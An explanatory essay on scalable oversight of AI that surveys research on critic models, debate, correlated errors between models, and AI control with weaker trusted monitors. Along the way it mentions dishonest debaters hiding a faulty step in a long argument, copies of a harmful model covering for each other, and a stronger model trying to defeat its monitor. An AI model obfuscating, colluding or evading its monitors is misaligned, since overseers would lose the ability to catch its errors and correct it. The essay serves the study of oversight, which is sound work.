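Employing five radiologists for every scan would be very expensive, so researchers are trying to use AI as the second reviewer. One model can critique another's work to show the overseer where to look. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model to criticise computer code. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model sometimes invented bugs. People working with it found about as many real bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer invented ones.

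In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge could supervise models that knew more than she did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help.

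Those judges had the unusual advantage of a tool that confirmed whether the debaters' quotations came from the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate generally beat advice from a single model, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

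More recent results are also mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately after a debate than after advice from one AI. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) had models play overseer and opponent in several games, and estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating scale. The estimated success rate was about 52% in debate, but only about 10% when the overseer had to find a flaw hidden in code. In the 2026 experiments by Xu and colleagues, the AI's suggestions helped people with hard questions mainly when the AI's own answer was already right.

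A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that nobody can find the faulty step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate that provably avoids this under certain assumptions. One assumption, that the correct argument doesn't depend on very small differences in probability, may not hold for messy real questions.

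### Who checks the helper?

An AI assistant can also be wrong, so people who need one to check a model may need another to check the assistant, and so on. This regress matters most when the assistant shares the faults of the model it checks, because it will then miss the errors the overseer needs to find.

An AI critic that misses errors can leave the radiologist worse off than no critic. Suppose that alone she catches 60% of her software's errors. With the critic, she catches every error it flags, but she relaxes when it flags nothing and catches only 20% of the rest. If the critic flags a share $g$ of the errors, she catches $g + 0.2(1-g)$. A critic that flags 80% raises her catch rate to 84%. One that shares many of the software's blind spots and flags only 30% lowers it to 44%. The critic helps only if it flags more than half of the errors.

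Using a critic model from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of tests, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Two copies of a model with harmful aims might also deliberately cover for each other.

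Checking may also get harder as models improve. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

The regress can stop where people have a check that doesn't require trusting another capable model, such as the program that verified the Riemann proof. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) suggest another approach, in which a weaker model that people have better reason to trust monitors a stronger one and sends the most suspicious outputs to humans. The weaker model is less likely to be capable of a hidden plan but may miss a subtle attack, so the researchers tested the arrangement by having the stronger model try to defeat it.

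The radiologist's hospital could test its critic on cases where the outcome is known. Over several months, it could collect scans that the software had marked clear but where surgeons later found a bleed, and count how many the critic flags. It should also include scans of patients who turned out to be healthy, since a critic that flagged everything would pass the first test.
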